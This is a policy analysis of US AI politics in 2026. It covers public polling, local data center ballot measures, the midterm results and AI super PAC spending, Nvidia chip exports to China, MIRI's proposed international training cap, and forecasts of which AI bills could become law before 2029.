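| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | 64% think AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | About 80% call it "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control |
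| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Voters, in their own words | Under 0.5% name AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Voters | 3% pick AI as the most important problem facing the country |
| Exit poll reported by Time, November 2026 | People who had voted | 56% call data centers a "major" factor in their vote for Congress |

*Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, cites a Gallup finding that 71% of Americans oppose building AI data centers near them, and reports broad agreement across the political spectrum. This does not mean that 71% favor candidates who want stricter AI guardrails, since someone could oppose a nearby data center and still be happy to use ChatGPT.

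*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the AP-NORC survey's findings on AI itself. Respondents wanted the government to protect workers about as much as they wanted AI under human control. Only about half rated promoting innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

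Other surveys had similar results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said that AI was moving too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another in which just over half opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

The public therefore seems open to slower AI development as well as fewer data centers. But it is easy to answer "too fast" when the question includes no downside to slowing down. Most adults in the AP-NORC survey also wanted the government to grow the economy, and people could respond very differently to a question about a compute cap that might lower growth or stock prices.

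### The ballot measures

News reports gave different totals for the local votes of November 3. The most detailed count, by Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, separates measures that voters passed from those they rejected:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centers completely | 5 |
| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 |
| Imposed six-month moratoriums | 3 |
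| Adopted zoning rules | 2 |
| Required voter approval for certain projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking certain tax breaks | 1 |
| Expressed opposition in advisory votes | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps toward construction | 6 |
| Refused to express support in advisory votes | 7 |
| **Total favoring limits** | **40** |

The forty-first was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments, including data centers. Nine of the 40 were advisory, so 31 had legal effect.

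This breakdown explains most of the disagreement between the counts. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described 41 measures in ten states as restricting construction, but some would have allowed it, and voters rejected those. Semafor counted more than 30 localities in nine states, according to Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). There are fewer localities than measures because some places voted on more than one measure (Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings). The tenth state in CNBC's count is North Dakota, where the restriction failed.

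People usually petition for a ballot measure after someone proposes a data center nearby, so the towns that hold such votes are not a random sample of the country. Even so, 40 of 41 is lopsided, and all six measures that voters decided earlier in the year went the same way.

### Congress, governors and campaign money

Democrats gained seven Senate seats, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they also flipped the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa. *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the states where they flipped governorships hold 37% of the country's planned data center capacity.

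In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate by defeating Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". In Michigan, Republican Mike Rogers lost his Senate race even though he had backed a moratorium.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reported that super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. About $170 million of the total was crypto money, leaving roughly $80 million from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, the network that supports AI safeguards, called this a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

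That is too strong, because the industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, largely stayed out of close general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's analysis of spending up to late October. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. AI super PACs as a whole had put 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

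Leading the Future and Public First fought mainly in the primaries, where they spent a combined $50.7 million. Of this, they spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Bores, Leading the Future's first target, lost his primary in June. He told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

By the fall the network looked weaker. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that the network reported no new donations for the third quarter, while groups favoring AI safety had become a major source of money. A member of Congress might now worry less about the network's attack ads, though it still had enough cash to attack another politician as a warning to others.

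### Did AI decide votes?

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) wrote that outside some local races and ballot measures, AI "does not seem to have *decided* people's votes". Chow (2026) gave AI a larger role in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, arguing that anger over data centers helped fuel Democratic victories.

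In an exit poll that Mathis (2026) quotes from Time in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, 56% of voters called data centers a major factor. Yet fewer than one in 200 voters had named AI or data centers as their top issue. The difference in questions explains much of the gap. A voter can have several major factors but only one top issue, and people tend to agree that a subject matters when a pollster brings it up. The 56% figure probably overstates how many votes changed.

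The share of voters who named AI or data centers may understate the issue's influence, because some who voted on the cost of living may have been thinking of their power bills and blaming data centers for them. But if only those who named AI or data centers had switched from Republican to Democrat, the margin would have moved by less than one percentage point. That would decide only very close races, and many of those voters probably supported Democrats already.

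Campaigns acted as though the issue affected how people voted. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee suggested messages that mentioned AI or data centers, often attacking Republicans over $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers. But in one Montana ad, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI itself might cause human extinction.

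Transformer's view fits this evidence best. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of an article by the journalist Casey Newton, reports that voters also punished Republicans for high prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. AI contributed to the first two. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who helped write the FRONTIER Act, goes further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), arguing that the midterms were a vote for AI guardrails. The polls support her claim that voters want guardrails, but the congressional results do not show that they voted for that reason.

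### How well a construction ban limits AI

Technology shares fell on fears that the election would slow the data center buildout, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Goldman Sachs told clients to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity.

That 45% is capacity at risk of delay, and companies could end up losing much less. Suppose a developer has 1,000 megawatts of data centers and plans to add 500 over the next year. If moratoriums block 45% of the addition, it ends the year with 1,275 megawatts instead of 1,500, a loss of 15%. If it moves two-thirds of the blocked projects to other states in time, the loss falls to 5%. In either case, the developer can still do a training run that needs 300 megawatts, but its customers get slower service or pay more because of the shortage.

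A ban would limit AI development more if it stopped a site designed for one very large training run, because scattered smaller buildings are a poor substitute. Limits on size are therefore the closest local politics has come to a compute cap. Activists in Ohio have proposed a statewide ban on data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. A site just under that limit could hold about 18,000 of the chips in the earlier example, which draw 1.4 kilowatts each. A similar nationwide rule would seriously hinder frontier training unless developers learned to link many small sites. In Ohio alone, it would mostly lead developers to build large sites in other states.

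The new governors may also struggle to keep their promises. Democrats took the Texas House but not the state Senate, so Hinojosa would need some Republican votes to enact a moratorium. Republicans kept both chambers in Ohio. A governor without a friendly legislature can still tighten permits, as Shapiro did, or veto new tax breaks. Politico, which Mathis also quotes, expected the results to make data centers more expensive without halting their spread. It said the new governors might try to balance voters' dislike of data centers against the economic benefits of building them.

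Mathis relays Politico's suggestion that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon could turn to states with fewer restrictions, and Newton adds that companies could go abroad "or even into space". Elon Musk said on election night that data centers in space were looking appealing, but a company that needs more capacity next year cannot wait for them. Moving to another state may delay a project by months, even if that state is eager, because a new site needs land, power and permits. Fewer states will be eager if opposition is as common everywhere as the Gallup poll suggests. Trump can offer federal land, where local zoning has less force, but a site there still needs electricity.

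A federal moratorium would stop companies from building new data centers in other states, leaving only foreign sites. Companies could still train models in existing data centers and, unless the law also banned upgrades, install more efficient chips there. A construction ban might hardly slow the leading developers for the first year or so, but its effect would grow as they needed more space than they had.

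The voters behind these bans may or may not also support limits on training. Saunders observes that the backlash arrived "attached to a utility bill rather than to a technology". A family that voted against a data center because of its power bill gains nothing directly from licensing frontier models, and its bill would give it no reason to object if the company trained the same model in another state. The same family may also be among the 64% who think AI is moving too fast, or may fear losing a job to it. Advocates of training limits can appeal to those worries, but they would have to do so separately, because a rate guarantee can give voters lower bills without limiting training.

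## China, chip exports and the prospects of an international limit

A state that bans data centers can push them into the next state, and the Trump administration expects something similar between countries. If the United States slowed AI development and China did not, Americans would face much the same danger with less power to do anything about it.

This is the administration's best argument against strict limits, and an agreement with China would greatly weaken it. In late 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions, but not to limit the training or release of any model.

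### The race argument

If a Chinese company built a model that could shut down power grids, an American law against building such models would not protect American grids, and it might leave their defenders with weaker tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November, calling the American lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

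Suppose that in January 2028 American companies would build the first model capable of causing a catastrophe, and that Chinese companies would follow seven months later. If the Americans stopped work entirely, a Chinese company would build the first such model in August. The United States would have given up its whole lead to gain seven more months to prepare.

That example assumes that Chinese companies would progress just as fast without new American models to learn from. American developers have accused Chinese rivals of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese progress might slow too, which would make the delay longer than seven months. Nobody has a good estimate of how much longer.

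The race argument also depends on how far ahead the United States is, how many advanced chips China can get, and whether China would restrain its own companies.

The lead seems to be months rather than years. The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Such comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. The lead in chips is probably longer. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so.

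Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. This is a form of licensing for releases, which the United States does not have, although Chinese officials use it largely to control political content. But China has no known cap on training, so a Chinese developer can train as large a model as its chips allow. American policy on chip exports is therefore a good test of how seriously the administration takes its own argument.

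### Selling chips to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Trump has both tightened and loosened those controls:

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Nvidia stops selling it there |
| May 2025 | Commerce says it will not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Companies are unsure which older guidance still applies |
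| July–August 2025 | Trump lets H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, a much stronger chip | Commerce changes its licensing policy in January |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts reviewing H200 applications one by one, and Trump puts a 25% tariff on the chips | Ten Chinese companies win approval, but Beijing restricts imports |
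| November 2026 | Commerce restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries | Existing providers have 90 days to get a license |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the H200 for Nvidia. The chips are shipped first to the United States, which collects the tariff on them as imports before they go on to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips are sent this way.

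Few H200s had reached mainland China by the fall. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that the quantity was very small (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

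By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to import them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 is about as fast as the chips in the earlier example, 100,000 of which performed 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. In the same time, 10,000 H200s could perform a tenth as many operations. If one company could link all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, it could complete the whole run in 15 days.

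On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It did not say why or whether it would resume. Three days later Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license.

### Do the sales contradict the race argument?

Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit. If a few months' lead is valuable enough to rule out safety laws at home, it is hard to see why the government should allow sales to China of hardware that might shorten it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressured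 his staff to approve sales faster.

Defenders reply that China will get computing power with or without American chips. They argue that if its companies build on Nvidia's chips and software, they will find it costly to switch, the United States will keep some leverage over them, and Nvidia will earn money to develop its next chip. If they cannot buy American chips, they will buy from Huawei and help it catch up. The administration also points out that it is allowing sales of older chips and holding back the Blackwell series, which is a generation ahead.

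Beijing's import restrictions weaken the defenders' case. China limited H200 imports to make its companies less dependent on American technology, which suggests that it understood the strategy and refused to go along. James found that Chinese chips were already taking over the home market. But the same restrictions have kept the damage small so far. The critics are right about the inconsistency, though Chinese and American policy together limited the number of chips that reached the mainland.

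The inconsistency weakens the administration's claim that a domestic limit would sacrifice a lead it otherwise guards carefully. The race argument could still be right, because the chip sales and a unilateral slowdown could both be mistakes.

### Limits on China's computing power

The administration tightened the rules in November, during a scandal at Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after the New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the affair had compromised company secrets or national security. Huang got his job back after Trump vouched for him, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

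A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in Malaysia and train its model over the internet. The new rule deals with this remote access by requiring an exporter to get a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Because the rule controls the physical chips, it avoids the question of whether remote use is an export, a question that had weakened Commerce's case against Anthropic in June.

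Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. Data centers that share work as one system count together, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting 2,000 H200s among three linked buildings.

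Commerce also began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. At the same time, it formally repealed most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including a category for controlling exports of AI model weights. That category was one of the few existing tools for limiting the models themselves rather than the hardware they run on.

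The rule exposed a division inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd for an agency to say about its own regulation. Bessent had openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chips, and within days he was playing it down.

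Congress may go further. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits and that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills. One, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more power over exports and ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

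On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of these bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to add three of them to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has not yet voted. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump may have no choice but to bargain.

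Republicans are now close to passing a binding limit on AI hardware against the interests of the world's leading AI chip company. They can do this because the limit falls on China. Preemption of state AI laws failed to get into the same bill a year earlier. The race argument can thus win votes for restrictions as well as against them, but it is little help to anyone who wants to restrict US companies such as OpenAI.

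### What an international limit would require

The race argument would lose most of its force if China accepted the same limit and the United States could check that it was complying. The most detailed proposal for such a deal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues (2025) published it in November of that year as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

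- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or spend more than 10^23 on further training of an existing one. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24.
- Countries must find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and keep those clusters in facilities that inspectors can monitor.
- Research that would make training much more efficient, or make cheating easier to hide, is illegal.
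- A country that refuses to comply faces penalties that begin with measures like trade restrictions. As a last resort, other countries may disable its AI facilities.

The cap is very low. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, from 2023, took 2 × 10^25. Under this cap, a developer could train a model with about three times as much computation as GPT-3, but nowhere near as much as GPT-4. People could keep using existing models.

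The chips in the earlier example each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run at the cap takes

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

This much computation would take 1,000 chips 29 days. A group of 16 chips, the largest that would escape registration, would need almost five years. Scher and colleagues presumably set the registration threshold so low because a cheater could otherwise run a slightly bigger cluster in each of many basements and combine the results.

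For comparison, Meta expects Hyperion, the data center it is building in Louisiana, to draw at least 2 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site could hold about 1.4 million of the same chips. They would reach MIRI's cap in half an hour, and newer chips would take less time. In a year, the site could do about 18,000 runs of the maximum legal size.

Trump's 2025 permitting order speeds up approvals for sites like Meta's Hyperion. The agreement would still let Meta run existing models there under supervision, but it would forbid the much better models that investors expect.

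Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record new ones as they leave the factory. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to count. Nash reports that federal investigators are examining whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips to China. The US government has been unable to keep track of American chip exports in peacetime, and under an agreement it would also have to trust China's count of Chinese chips.

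Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. Chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups, but a large training run needs heavy traffic between groups, so inspectors could look for that traffic or physically limit it. The ban on research would be the hardest part to enforce, because a better training method can be stored on a laptop. Without that ban, though, the cap would grow weaker every year as training methods improved.

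Some of this machinery already exists or may soon. Commerce's November rule requires data center operators to add up computing power across linked sites and identify their actual customers. The Chip Security Act would add chip tracking. A customer who rented 760 H200s, the most a provider can offer Chinese companies without triggering the new license requirement, would need about 38 days to reach MIRI's cap. The administration has therefore decided that clusters of roughly this size require government control, but only for Chinese companies. Its rule relies on what exporters know about their customers and does not provide for on-site inspections, the part of an international limit that both governments would find hardest to accept.

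Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A looser agreement, such as one with a cap at 10^27 operations, would cause less immediate conflict with construction plans and need fewer inspections, but it would permit models more capable than today's.

### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments announced the results in nearly identical sentences, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major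 breakthroughs but reported analysts' view that such working groups can keep disputes from escalating.

In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House has not published its framework for such tests, so Chinese officials could learn about parts of it before the American public does.

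The warning channel is vaguer. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement doesn't restrict AI developers, however, and it has no announced means of verification.

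Other governments have tried to include more countries. On November 9 six of them, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the document has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The two companies' absence matters less than it would for a stricter document, since they already committed to outside audits in the Accord they signed in September.

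On November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can convene governments but cannot bind them, and the United States can veto any limit proposed in the Security Council. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies.

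### Would Trump prefer a deal to a law?

There is some reason to think so. In September Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown from Altman and other executives as "a hoax", but later that month he agreed with Xi on a warning channel. He has also treated AI policy as something to trade, since he decided to allow H200 sales to China after a summit with Xi.

Trump may care less about the content of a limit than about who sets it, and a deal between leaders lets him set it himself. The military agreement is the best evidence for this. Trump agreed with Xi on a principle related to the one that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for defending, and his Treasury secretary called the agreement a major achievement of the trip.

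The evidence that Trump would oppose a limit is more direct. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Someone who believes that has little reason to accept parity with China. Nothing he has agreed to with Xi so far requires any company to stop training for even a day, whereas a cap would threaten the investment behind much of the country's growth.

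Xi's willingness to accept a limit is also uncertain. A freeze helps a country that is behind, so his appeals for coordination may be both sincere and self-interested. But he might refuse a cap that locked in an American advantage in chips, or demand an end to export controls in return for accepting one. Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations. The remote access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

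Even if Trump agreed on a training cap with Xi, *Medellín v. Texas* suggests that he would need a statute, or a treaty written to take effect as domestic law, to enforce it against Google. But he would then be asking Congress for a limit instead of threatening to veto one, and he could answer the China objection by pointing to Xi's signature. The two are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

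## What analysts think can become law before 2029

Trump would need Congress to make American companies comply with a deal with Xi. Without a deal, Congress could limit those companies only with Trump's cooperation or the votes of many Republicans. The Congress that meets on January 3, 2027, will sit until 17 days before he leaves office. Most analysts think its Democratic majorities can at least send him AI bills, but they disagree about how strict a bill he would let become law.

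A law requiring audits and incident reports has a realistic chance of passing. A licensing law would probably pass only if Trump changed his mind or a quarter of Senate Republicans defied him.

### The votes in the new Congress

By November 24, Democrats had won 259 House seats and Republicans 173, with one race in Minnesota and two in Louisiana still open, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, including two independents who sit with them. If every member votes and the Democrats stay united, a bill needs this much Republican help:

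| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate after debate ends | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three open House races, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. An override would still be harder in the Senate, where 11 of the 44 Republicans, or one in four, would have to defy Trump, compared with about one in six in the House.

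The failed overrides of January 2026 suggest how close the House might come. Democrats then held 213 seats, so at least 35 of the 248 votes to override the Colorado water veto came from Republicans. Thirty-five Republicans would be enough in the new House. But they were 16% of House Republicans at the time, and the same share of the new, smaller group would be only 28, three votes short of an override. Republicans who survive a Democratic landslide also tend to come from safer districts, where a primary challenger backed by Trump is a bigger threat than a Democrat.

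That threat has limits. The White House called a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One race in Utah is weak evidence about Congress, but it shows that a Republican can fight the White House over AI and still win higher office.

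For *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson (2026) interviewed several scholars of Congress, including Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution. Binder said a bill written to win four Republican senators might move far enough from the Democrats' starting position to attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological center. With all 56 Democrats, twelve Republicans would bring the total to 68 votes, one more than needed to override a veto. Some would probably switch sides after a veto, as House Republicans did in January. Still, her point suggests that bills will tend either to fall short of 60 votes or to pass easily, and a president thinks harder about vetoing a bill that passed easily.

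Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override a veto no longer looked inconceivable, particularly for bills that return authority from the president to Congress. Most AI licensing proposals would instead give the executive branch more power. A bill that fits Wallach's description would set rules for powers officials already use. For example, it could require the White House to publish its secret framework for model reviews, or specify when the Commerce Department may shut off a model by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

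Trump could also let a bill become law without his signature by neither signing nor vetoing it for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. A president who had called AI regulation a conspiracy could use this to avoid both a signing ceremony and an override vote he might lose.

All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January and start the legislative process over, though a bill's list of supporters from 2026 is still a guide to its prospects.

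### Four forecasts and what separates them

The most optimistic forecast comes from Hashim, who edits Transformer and used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization close to the AI safety movement. The day after the election, he predicted that Congress would pass a frontier model bill in the first few months of 2027. He expects it to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, the audit and reporting bill that House members introduced in July, and to include "mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models". Mandatory approval is licensing, so he is forecasting that a strict limit on development will reach Trump's desk, perhaps by spring.

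Hashim gives several reasons why Trump might sign it, though he says that with Trump "nothing is certain". Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him toward the AI industry. Hashim expects the companies to soften their opposition, since they have to work with this Congress and may face a Democratic president in 2029. He also expects Republicans who have just watched colleagues lose their seats to be more willing to oppose Trump.

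Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) writes that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed rules, but that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that wants a light touch. He concludes that this favors modest legislation aimed at core concerns. Both men treat Trump as the main limit on what can become law, but they disagree about how much he would accept.

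Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, a news analysis published by Axios on September 14, was more pessimistic than either. He wrote that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026 and probably through early 2029, whoever won Congress, though political pressure might lead to narrow bipartisan measures. His analysis predates the election, and the size of the Democratic victory reduced the number of Republican votes a bill needs in the Senate. But he also argued that Democrats agreed the matter was urgent but had no common plan. Winning more seats does not solve that problem, and a majority that includes new senators from Texas, Kansas and South Carolina may find it harder to agree on a plan.

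*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, a legal analysis by Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick for Lawfare (2026), falls between these views. It argues that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Lawfare's contributors are lawyers and scholars with varied views, so publishing there indicates little about a writer's preferences. If both predictions come true, the federal law will override state laws only in part, which is much less than the White House asked for in March.

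Scholars of Congress are more cautious about bipartisan bills of any kind. Casey Burgat of George Washington University told Stevenson that he saw little room for bipartisan legislation, so the majority's most immediate effect would come through investigations. Wallach expects Democrats to pass some popular bills knowing that Trump will veto them, to show voters what they would do after 2028. This is a problem for Hashim's forecast, because a party that wants a campaign issue may prefer a strict bill that Trump vetoes to a weaker one that he signs.

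The chance that any bill becomes law is

chance that Congress passes it × (chance that Trump accepts it + chance that he vetoes it × chance of an override).

Suppose Congress has a 60% chance of passing a licensing bill, Trump has a 10% chance of accepting it, and an override has a 5% chance of success. The bill's overall chance is then about 9%. An audit and reporting bill with corresponding chances of 70%, 50% and 10% has an overall chance of about 39%. Nobody has measured these inputs, and reasonable people could double or halve them. Even if Congress were certain to pass the licensing bill, its overall chance would rise only to about 15%, whereas raising Trump's chance of accepting it from 10% to 50% would bring it to about 32%. Hashim's optimism therefore depends much more on his reading of Trump than on his reading of the election.

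Some analysts would spend the two years on resilience instead. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan have long been skeptical of controlling risk by restricting models. A resilience bill might, for example, pay hospitals and water utilities to replace vulnerable software. It would cost money but would not delay any developer, so it would avoid the main dispute with Trump. But it would do little about the danger that worries Amodei, a model that its own developer cannot control.

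### The bills, from lightest to strictest

In September 2026, Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in Congress, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Few analysts have rated individual bills, so the last column here is a rough judgment based on the forecasts and votes above. "Yes" means that either Trump has to accept the bill or Congress has to override his veto.

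| Proposal | Bill or draft | Main backers | Needs Trump? | Chance before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | Existing committees, or a new select committee on AI | Democratic committee chairs, Ruben Gallego | No | Nearly certain |
| Incident reports and audits | FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan | Yes | Fair |
| Compulsory federal testing | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Yes | Low to fair |
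| Liability | Bills in preparation | Democrats | Yes | Low |
| Emergency shutdown | House "kill switch" bill, and a Senate bill by John Kennedy | Members of both chambers | Yes | Low to fair |
| Power to block a release | Draft from the Senate talks of September 2026 | Some Senate negotiators | Yes | Low |
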